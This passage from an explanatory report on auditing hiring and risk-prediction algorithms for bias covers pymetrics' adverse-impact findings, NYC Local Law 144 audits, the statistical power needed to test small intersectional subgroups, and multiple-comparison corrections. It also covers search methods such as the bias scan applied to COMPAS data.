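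The affected positions made up about a tenth of the total but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they attracted more applications than most. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper that is the share of applications.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap between Black and White applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

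Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 17% of the positions tested showed adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Pooling groups of people can hide adverse impact, just as pooling jobs can. Positions with adverse impact on women as a whole received only 0.6% of women's applications, but positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications. For Black men, the share was 35%. Both shares are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compared each combination of race and sex with the most selected combination, a more demanding benchmark.

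Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release. An outside audit, which Brookings praised for its depth, examined seven models and found that the modelling process met the legal standard. But if one in ten of the company's models had adverse impact, a random sample of seven would include none of them almost half the time. Brookings suggests that auditors consider sampling separately within each job category, which would at least prevent one kind of job from dominating the sample.

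### Who is missing from the count

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not guess the race of the others. They tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. The 82 affected positions are 10.6% of those 772 and 4.7% of all 1,746. The 30 applicants could be of any race, so a position could qualify with only a few Black applicants, in which case only a very large gap would be statistically significant.

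Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count applicants who did not report their race or positions that were not tested. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since nobody knows whether gaps are larger or smaller among applicants who did not report their race.

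The study also applies a US standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Many of the affected positions may therefore fall outside US law. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify a gap, or whether another model would have worked as well for the employer with a smaller gap. The results come from one vendor's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

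### The same people, rejected repeatedly

Selection rates also cannot show whether a vendor's software keeps rejecting the same people. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none. The vendor's average rejection rate was 42%, so if each decision had been independent at that rate, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, again far more than chance would produce.

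Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly score the same data. Forty-two models served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could get the same score twice.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that reliance on a single vendor produces this clustering. They compare it with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. But those researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so rejections would cluster under any competent screening, human or automated. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

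The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, though still to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

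### What pooling is good for

A serious weakness of testing each job separately is that most jobs have too few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not run any tests for Black applicants in 974 of the 1,746 positions. A small gap spread evenly across many jobs could also be statistically insignificant in each one, yet affect a great many people.

Pooled data can reveal such a gap. The study's figures imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 638,000 from White applicants. With samples that large, the 5.8 percentage point difference between their selection rates is roughly 40 standard errors. Pymetrics' pooled result was therefore evidence only that the ratio of the rates was above 0.8, not that the rates were equal. Some of the difference may come from which jobs each group applied for.

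Under the EEOC's guidelines, when the numbers for a job are too small to be reliable, an employer or agency may consider evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if the procedure was used in the same way in similar circumstances. This supports combining data from employers who use the same model for similar jobs, but not from warehouse and finance jobs screened by different models. Pymetrics had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so pooling by model would enlarge many samples without mixing different tools.

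A tester can also keep most of the benefit of a large sample by comparing groups within each job and then averaging the differences. In the worked example, the gap is zero in the warehouse and 20 points in finance. The jobs are equally large, so the average is 10 points, which is 3.7 standard errors from zero. This method prevents the reversal because it never compares warehouse applicants with finance applicants. It would still miss the gaps for doctors and nurses, which cancel in the average, so the tester also needs to publish how much the gap varies between jobs.

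### What New York City requires

New York City requires one version of this test. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the results are public, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

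An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool produces a score rather than a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Few employers advance as many as half of their applicants, and the gap between groups can be much smaller at the median than near the top. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the higher-scoring group makes up 90% of applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84 at the median, but 0.65 if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

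The city's rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the city's worked example, a vendor supplies data from multiple employers, and the calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues criticise this merging because it hides differences between positions and even between employers. Merging the pymetrics data in this way would have produced reassuring ratios for each racial group.

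Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd way to decide whether a sample is large enough, since an auditor could leave out a group of 80,000 in a pool of 4.2 million applications but not a group of five in a pool of 200.

The ratios exclude people whose race or sex is unknown, although the auditor must report how many there are. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, points out that employers may have this information only if candidates choose to give it. It also objects that the audits do not check whether a tool can assess the abilities a job requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in auditing, notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to interpret the evidence. The law sets no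 minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with poor results have more reason to decide that the law does not apply. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of the system and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

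The state's Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but employers could still meet the requirement with pooled figures unless the city also requires a separate impact ratio for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

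## How small a group can a test say anything about?

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each pymetrics position separately, more than half of the positions had too few applicants for a comparison involving Black applicants. Any tester who divides people into finer groups has the same problem. A small group's error rate varies a lot by chance, and the more groups a tester compares, the more likely one of them is to look bad by chance.

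### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss one real gap in five. Suppose a system gets 5% of people wrong in one group and 10% in another. To detect this gap at the 5% significance level, a tester needs the following number of people in each group:

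$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors wide to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 means that 80% of samples will show a gap that wide. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample has to contain about 21,500 people to include 430 of its members. Smaller gaps require far larger samples. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 people per group, and a random sample would need more than 73,000 people to include that many of the 2% group.

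A tester needs only about 285 members of the small group when comparing them with all other users, because the other users' error rate is then known almost exactly. If most of the work is checking outcomes, and the operator already knows who belongs to which group, the tester can check 430 people from each group instead of 21,500 random users.

Error rates that apply only to some people make matters worse. If one person in ten has the outcome, a comparison of false negative rates needs 4,300 members per group to supply 430 usable cases. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, simulated a true gap of five percentage points in a measure that includes the true positive rate. The test detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 people per group, 45% with 4,000 and 88% with 12,000. No subgroup in the paper's benchmark had even 8,000. (The paper also lists a smallest detectable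 gap of 1.6 points at 8,000 people per group. That doesn't fit its own figure of 73% power for a five-point gap, probably because it counts all patients and not just those with the outcome.)

Low power also exaggerates the gaps a test does find. With 50 people per group and true rates of 5% and 10%, the measured gap has a standard error of 5.2 points, so it must exceed 10 points to be significant. That happens about one time in six, and the measured gap is then at least twice the real one.

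### Groups too small to show any gap

Samples shrink quickly when testers look at intersectional subgroups, which combine several attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. One sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands made 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide a gap just as pooling different jobs can.

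Some groups are so small that no result could count as evidence that a system treats them worse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before a tester can conclude that the system treats it worse. If the system treated the group like everyone else, it would refuse all 35 with probability 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the limit in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5% level. With fewer members, even total refusal is compatible with chance. If the system refuses only half of all applicants, a group of ten can show a gap only if at least nine are refused. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone". Many small groups will fall into it when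 they apply to highly selective employers.

Flagging every gap above a fixed size, without considering statistical uncertainty, is unreliable. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data 20 times, each time training a model on one part and testing it on the other. For one small subgroup, a rule that flags any gap in selection rates above ten percentage points found a violation in about half of the splits, so the result depended on which people happened to be in the test data. In a dataset of US incomes, the same rule missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group.

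Their own method uses the ordinary confidence interval if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which in effect adds one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to each group. If a system refused all five members of a group, the ordinary standard error would be zero, as it was for NPL's searches without a false positive. The Bayesian estimate would instead put the refusal rate between 54% and almost 100%.

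The choice of test can matter as well as the number of people. *FairTree* (2026) simulated samples of 500 people and compared two ways of testing whether a model's errors differ between groups. One kept high power when the smaller group had 100 members, while the other had low power even when the groups were equal in size.

### Sixty comparisons and one false alarm

Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands produce 60 subgroups. Suppose a system treats all of them identically, and a tester makes 60 independent comparisons at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the tester will get three on average. A tester who searches the data for groups that nobody has named makes many more comparisons.

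The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, to count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. The correction also reduces the test's power. With 430 people per group, the chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 10% falls from 80% to about 30%, and the tester would need about 960 people per group to bring it back to 80%.

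The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the hiring positions, tolerates some false alarms, as long as they are a small share of the groups flagged. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with *k* × 0.05/60. The tester then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. Suppose these are the six smallest p-values and the other 54 are above 0.05:

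| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag all six groups. Bonferroni flags two and Benjamini-Hochberg flags five. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the third group, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fifth group's p-value is within its limit.

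With Benjamini-Hochberg, the tester gives up assurance about any particular group. If it flags 20 groups, one may well be a false alarm, and the tester can't tell which. Its guarantee also assumes that the comparisons are independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not hold when groups overlap.

With both corrections, each extra group tested makes every other gap harder to establish. Both also fail if the tester runs 60 comparisons and reports only five, so Ferrara and colleagues urge testers to report every measure they tried. A tester can avoid much of the loss of power by naming a few groups of particular concern in advance and testing those separately. For the rest, Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice for a first screening, because a false alarm leads only to a second test. The tester can then check the flagged groups on new data, where a strict correction takes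 away little power because there are few comparisons.

### Borrowing from other groups

A tester who cannot find more members of a small group can still use information from other groups. The simplest way is shrinkage, which moves each group's measured rate towards the average, and further for smaller groups.

Suppose a system's average error rate is 10%, and the true rates of different groups typically differ from that by about three percentage points. In one group of 25 people, the system makes six errors, a rate of 24%. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If there were 32 groups of this size and all had a true rate of 10%, about one of them would have six or more errors by chance. The empirical Bayes formula, one of the methods that Herlihy and colleagues tested, gives

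$$\text{shrunken rate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times (\text{measured rate} - \text{average})$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, which the tester estimates from how much more the measured rates vary than chance would explain. σ is the standard error of this group's rate, √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25), or six points. The fraction is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, so the estimate falls from 24% to 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 12.8%. Adding 100 imaginary people with the average error rate would give the same result, 16 errors among 125 people. The 95% interval changes from 12–36% to about 7.5–18%.

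But suppose the system really does fail for 24% of this group, perhaps because its members share a feature that is rare in the training data. If the measured rate is also 24%, the shrunken estimate depends on how many people the tester has:

| People in the group | Measured rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 24% | 17.0% |
| 400 | 24% | 21.2% |
| 2,500 | 24% | 23.5% |

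With 25 people, shrinkage turns a real gap of 14 points into one of less than three, and the new interval doesn't contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the groups' true rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (τ) of three points. On that assumption, a group 14 points above the average would be almost impossible, so the formula treats most of the difference as noise. The risk is greatest when one group differs sharply from many similar ones, because the similar groups make τ small.

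Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average across all groups, but it can hide the unusual group that a bias test is often meant to find. A tester who publishes shrunken rates should therefore publish the measured rates and group sizes next to them.

### Borrowing from the right groups

Moving every group's estimate towards one average ignores the traits that some groups share. Older Hispanic women probably resemble other older women, and other Hispanic patients, more than they resemble the average patient.

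*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses these similarities by building a second model of the first model's scores. The second model estimates how the scores are distributed for people with and without the outcome, depending on their sex, race, age and other characteristics. The tester then simulates many scores for each subgroup and calculates error rates from them. This uses more information than counting errors, because a score just below the threshold suggests that similar people will sometimes score above it.

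The researchers tested the method on data where they knew the right answers. In one experiment, they simulated five million people with heart disease risk scores and drew samples of up to 10,000. In another, they treated 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the whole population and drew samples of 5,000. The improvement over the plain estimates was largest for the smallest groups.

However, a badly chosen second model did worse than the plain estimate. When the simulated scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as race and age together, a model that only added up separate effects had much larger errors on one measure of accuracy. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the second model predicts data it has not seen, and returning to the plain estimate if it does badly. This check is likely to be least reliable in the smallest groups, because they have few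 people to check against. Miller and colleagues also warn that sharing data between groups makes the estimates correlated, which makes it harder to estimate the gap between two groups.

Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to predict each subgroup's error rate from its sex, race and age band, from clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for each of the 32 subgroups. A penalty pushes all these terms towards zero. With no penalty the regression reproduces the measured rates, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fitting.

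They also used diabetes admissions, with 73,988 as the population and 20 samples of 5,000. On six measures, their regression and two simpler shrinkage formulas were all substantially more accurate than the plain estimates, and the improvement was dramatic for groups of 25 or fewer. The model-based metrics did less well, and their 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. (The comparison may favour the regression a little, because only the regression had separate terms for each subgroup.)

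The regression's intervals were reliable and up to 20% narrower than the plain ones. That is equivalent to having up to 56% more people, so at best a group of 25 becomes about as informative as a group of 39. The gain is useful but still leaves such a group far short of the 285 or 430 people that a five-point gap requires. For false negative rates, the tests found no significant variation between groups, but the researchers conclude that their samples were too small to show whether the rates differed.

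A regression can also test whether an intersectional group has higher error rates than its separate attributes explain. A system might make more errors for Black women only because it makes more errors for Black people and for women, or there might be an additional gap. In data on five commercial speech recognition systems, error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. When Herlihy and colleagues treated all 4,282 recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate effects. But the recordings came from only 105 people. With one average per speaker, race and sex each still had an effect, but the evidence for an additional effect disappeared.

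### Significant excess

An operator that compares two models across hundreds of subgroups usually wants a single number. Reporting the largest gap tends to single out tiny groups with noisy rates. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. If the limit for this product is 0.01, a group that makes up half the population may have a gap of at most two percentage points, but a group that makes up 2% may have a gap of 50. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) warns that measures of intersectional fairness risk being nonsensical if they combine meaningless estimates, or morally inadequate if they lower the standard to make estimation possible.

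*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess. The tester calculates a 95% interval for each subgroup's gap, using Ferrara and colleagues' method. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. Otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end, so a gap of 15 points with an interval from 5 to 25 has an excess of 5 points. The model's score is the average excess over all subgroups.

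The paper applies the idea to gaps in true positive rates on public datasets. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, ordinary models had these results, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Dataset | People in the test data | Subgroups compared | Subgroups with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 40,700 | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 27 |
| German credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 |

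The credit model's subgroups had on average only about 11 people with the outcome, so a test could detect only a very large gap. The model therefore isn't necessarily fairer than the others. The 27 subgroups in the COMPAS data overlap, so they don't represent 27 separate problems. A young Black man counts in the groups for young people, Black people and men, and in each combination of them.

The paper also uses the idea in training, with a penalty that is strong only for gaps with enough evidence behind them. On the credit data, the penalised model predicted about as well as the original over a wide range of penalty strengths. Without the evidence requirement, a strong penalty also corrected gaps that may have been noise, which made the predictions no better than assigning everyone a 50% probability.

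Another experiment shows how often the test misses a real gap. The researchers created artificial groups with a true positive rate of 70%, compared with 85% for nearly everyone else. The test found this 15-point gap in 9% of cases when a group had about five relevant people, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a related simulation, the test flagged 7% of groups that had no gap. That is close to the 9% detection rate, so a result based on about five relevant people carries almost no information about whether a gap exists.

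The paper acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can remain uncertified, and that the training method then does little to reduce it. Testing fewer people can also make a system look better on this measure, as it can under NPL's criterion for an equitable system. With two-fifths as many people tested, the interval from 5 to 25 would widen to about −1 to 31, and the excess would fall from five points to zero with no change in the system. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same people.

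### Who has to prove what

Two other papers address how large a gap should count as a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that many tests check only whether a gap differs from zero. In a very large group, such a test will detect gaps too small to matter. The paper instead tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) flags a system only if there is at least a 95% probability that the gap exceeds a threshold, so it requires a larger measured gap when the estimate is less certain.

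Both approaches make false accusations less likely, but they put the burden of proof on the people who may be harmed, and the smallest groups find it hardest to meet. A regulator could instead require the operator to show that the gap is within the tolerance. With an interval from −1 to 31 points and a tolerance of five, neither the group nor the operator could prove its case.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a group as unresolved and publishing its measured gap, its interval, its size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the operator can't collect more data or combine the group with similar ones, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its decisions, which features it uses and how these relate to the protected attribute. For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes sample, this examination would probably reveal more than any error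 rate.

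## How are failing groups found when nobody has named them?

To find groups that a system fails but nobody has named, testers search its errors for patterns. If they compare only groups chosen in advance, such as sexes, ethnic groups and age bands, they may miss failures among people who share something else, like a short criminal record or a badly lit photograph.

Records of defendants or borrowers have columns, such as age and number of earlier offences, so a search can form groups by combining values from different columns. Photographs and free text lack such columns, so a tester must first work out what the failures have in common.

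### Scanning a table

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) presents the bias scan, a method that searches for the subgroup with the strongest statistical evidence that outcomes differ from a model's predictions. It needs each person's predicted probability, actual outcome and attributes. A subgroup can combine any set of values from each attribute, such as women with no earlier offences who are under 25 or over 60. An attribute with five values allows 31 such sets, so four such attributes define about 920,000 subgroups and five define nearly 29 million.

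The scan scores a subgroup by comparing two explanations of its outcomes. One is that the predictions are right. The other is that the predicted odds (the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence) are wrong by the same factor, *q*, for everyone in the subgroup. The score is the logarithm of how much better the second explanation fits:

$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \left[ \log(q)\sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S}\log(1 - p_i + q\,p_i) \right]$$

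Here *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted probability, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that person had the outcome and 0 if not. Suppose a model gives each of 200 people a 40% risk of reoffending, and 40 of them (20%) reoffend. The best *q* is 0.375 and the score is 18.3, so the outcomes are about 90 million times as likely under the second explanation. With only ten people, two of whom reoffended, the gap would be the same, but the score would be 0.9 and the outcomes only 2.5 times as likely. A high score therefore requires both a gap between predicted and actual rates and enough people to support it.

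Scoring every subgroup would take too long, so the scan starts with a random subgroup and improves it one column at a time. For example, it looks for the best set of age bands while keeping the other columns fixed. For a given *q*, each band contributes separately to the score and belongs in the subgroup if its contribution is positive. The scan can therefore put the bands in order and try about five sets instead of 31. It then does the same for the other columns, in random order, until no change to a single column raises the score. The scan may miss the best subgroup, because reaching a better one might require changing two columns at once. Restarting from other random subgroups makes this less likely.

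The best of a million subgroups will have a high score even if the model is perfect. To find out how high, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes for the same people using the model's probabilities, so the predictions are correct by construction. They run the whole search on the simulated data and record the best score, then repeat this many times. If the best score on the real data is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, it is significant at the 5% level. This needs no further correction for multiple comparisons, because each simulated search had as many chances to find a false pattern as the real one.

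Zhang and Neill also compared the scan with a regression that looks for combinations of attributes linked to errors. They planted a bias that affected 100 people. The regression did better when all 100 shared one combination of two or three attribute values. When the researchers spread the bias over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%.

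### What the scan found in COMPAS

Zhang and Neill applied the scan to ProPublica's records of 6,172 defendants, after converting each COMPAS score into a probability of reoffending. The scan then found that these probabilities took too little account of a defendant's record. After the researchers had added the number of earlier offences to the model, the scan found two more groups:

| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
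|---|---|---|---|
| More than five earlier offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No earlier offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with misdemeanours who scored 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The scan found no significant bias by race. This doesn't contradict ProPublica, because the scan tests calibration and ProPublica compared false positive rates.

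The exact list of scores in the last group is probably partly due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why COMPAS should overstate the risk of women who scored 3 or 6 but not those who scored 4 or 5. The women's group had a p-value of 0.035, compared with less than 0.005 for the young men. The scan can subtract a penalty for complicated definitions, and without one it had also included race and earlier offences in the definition of the women's group.

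Zhang and Neill checked the method on several other datasets by searching one half of the data and measuring the same subgroups in the other half. The bias in the second half was in the same direction but smaller, as expected, because a search favours subgroups in which chance has exaggerated a real gap. A tester should therefore report the gap from the half that was not searched.

A modest miscalibration can greatly affect who is ranked at the top. In a set of credit records, the scan found 825 borrowers whose average predicted risk of serious late payment was 90%, but only 79% of them paid that late. They made up 1.7% of the data but 470 of the 496 borrowers whom the model ranked as riskiest. Correcting their predictions would have reduced the 470 to 286.

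### Comparing like with like

The bias scan compares a subgroup's outcomes with the predictions made for that subgroup, so it can't show whether a system treats Black women differently from other women with similar records. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) extends the scan to test for such differences.

A tester using Conditional Bias Scan first chooses a protected group and a measure. To test the false positive rate of a tool that predicts reoffending, the tester keeps only the people who did not reoffend. A statistical model then estimates how often the tool flags people outside the protected group, giving more weight to those who resemble its members. The model uses this to predict how often the tool would flag each member if it treated them like similar people outside the group. The scan searches for the subgroup whose actual flags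 differ most from these predictions. A permutation test then repeats the search on shuffled data to check whether the difference is statistically significant.

In the COMPAS data, the strongest evidence of unequal false positive rates by race concerned Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 44% of Black men and 19% of others, a gap of 25 percentage points. Across both sexes, the gap was 22 points (42% and 20%). The search therefore narrowed ProPublica's finding to a group with a slightly larger gap, but did not reveal a different problem.

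Overall, COMPAS was well calibrated between defendants under 25 and older defendants. But a scan based on calibration found that, among men with no more than five earlier offences, the older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores.

The groups a scan flags depend heavily on the measure it uses. Boxer and colleagues simulated subgroups that had a higher base rate but calibrated predictions, and scans for unequal false positive rates flagged them. This follows from Chouldechova's identity. Boxer and colleagues also found that the largest gap in false positives by age was among young defendants arrested for felonies. Even a calibrated score would have produced some gap, because defendants under 25 reoffended more often than older ones (56% versus 46%).

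### Why a complete search is hard

Gaps between intersectional subgroups can also cancel out when each attribute is tested separately. A system that approves all Black men and white women and rejects all white men and Black women will pass every test of a single attribute if the four groups are equally large. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied how hard it is to rule out such patterns across many attributes.

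A subgroup's definition can require each yes-or-no attribute, require its absence or ignore it, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, subgroups, and 30 give about 200 trillion. An algorithm might not need to check them all, but Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning. This is the problem of finding a simple rule that predicts at least slightly better than guessing when no simple rule fits the data well.

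An auditor can label each person who did not commit fraud by whether the system wrongly flagged them. A rule that defines a subgroup with a high false positive rate then predicts these labels better than guessing. A fast method that always found such subgroups would therefore also solve the problem of learning predictive rules from labeled data. Computer scientists know of no fast method that does this for all data, even when each rule is only a list of required attributes.

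The proof concerns the worst case, and several assumptions make real searches easier. If the data has only a few columns, a computer can check every subgroup. The bias scan relies on a score that splits into separate contributions, and the subgroup it finds may not be the worst. GerryFair, a program by Kearns and colleagues, uses linear regression to predict where the errors are, so it is fast but can miss groups that don't follow a linear pattern.

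Boxer and colleagues compared these approaches by adding biases to 100 artificial versions of the COMPAS data. Their scan identified the affected people more accurately than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, though the advantage mostly disappeared when the bias affected the entire protected group. The comparison favored their scan because they defined the affected groups by sets of attribute values, the same form the scan searches for.

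A fast search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no group is failing. Computing time is the main limit on a more thorough search, because the amount of data needed rises much more slowly than the computing time. For groups above a minimum size, the number of people needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so testing 200 trillion subgroups takes only about three times as many people as testing 59,049.

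### Error bounds for many groups at once

A tester who can list the groups can also calculate bounds on every gap. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a group chosen in advance, but not for the group that looks worst after the tester sees the results. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that are all valid at the same time, so the tester can choose which groups to focus on after seeing the results.

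Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by resampling the data. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the original one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. The tester then calculates how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, relative to what is normal for a group of that size, and keeps only the largest movement across all groups. After several hundred resamples, the tester finds the value that 95% of these largest movements fall below, adjusts it for each group's size, and subtracts the result from that group's measured gap to get a lower bound.

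This is usually less strict than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for overlap between groups. Black women under 25 are also women under 25, so the two groups' gaps tend to move together, and testing both carries less risk of a false alarm than testing two unrelated groups. It is strictest for very small groups, whose standard errors are unreliable. In their examples, Cherian and Candès use an especially wide margin for groups that make up less than 1% of the data.

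The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, the bounds were supposed to all be valid 90% of the time, but they were 81% of the time with 200 observations and 88% with 1,600. With 100 observations, the bounds could confirm only 15% of the groups whose error really was below the chosen limit, compared with 74% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès limit errors differently when certifying that a system works well for a group than when flagging that it works poorly for one. A wrong certificate may leave people unprotected, so they keep the chance of even one wrong certificate small. For flags, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, set so that on average at most 10% of flags are false alarms.

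They applied both to the COMPAS data. With 90% confidence, flags on Black defendants were right at least 1.87 percentage points more often than flags on white defendants, which supports the vendor's claim about precision. They then checked 48 groups defined by race, sex and age. They singled out nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate at least five points above average, so ProPublica's finding about Black defendants partly reflected youth. They also singled out women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for precision at least five points below average. The vendor's preferred measure therefore shows a disadvantage to women but not to Black defendants overall. This fits Zhang and Neill's finding about women charged with misdemeanours, though both results come from ProPublica's data.

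These bounds still require the tester to define the groups before looking at the outcomes. The list of groups can be infinite, such as every possible age range, if the groups have a simple enough form. If the tester wants the data to suggest the groups, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data in two. The tester can use one half to produce a short list of groups, for example by fitting a decision tree and treating the end of each branch as a group, and use the other half to test them.

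### Images and text

No single pixel in a photograph shows that it was taken at night or that the person in it is wearing glasses. Researchers use the term "slice" for a set of inputs that share a recognisable feature and on which a model does worse than average, and they call the search for such sets "slice discovery".

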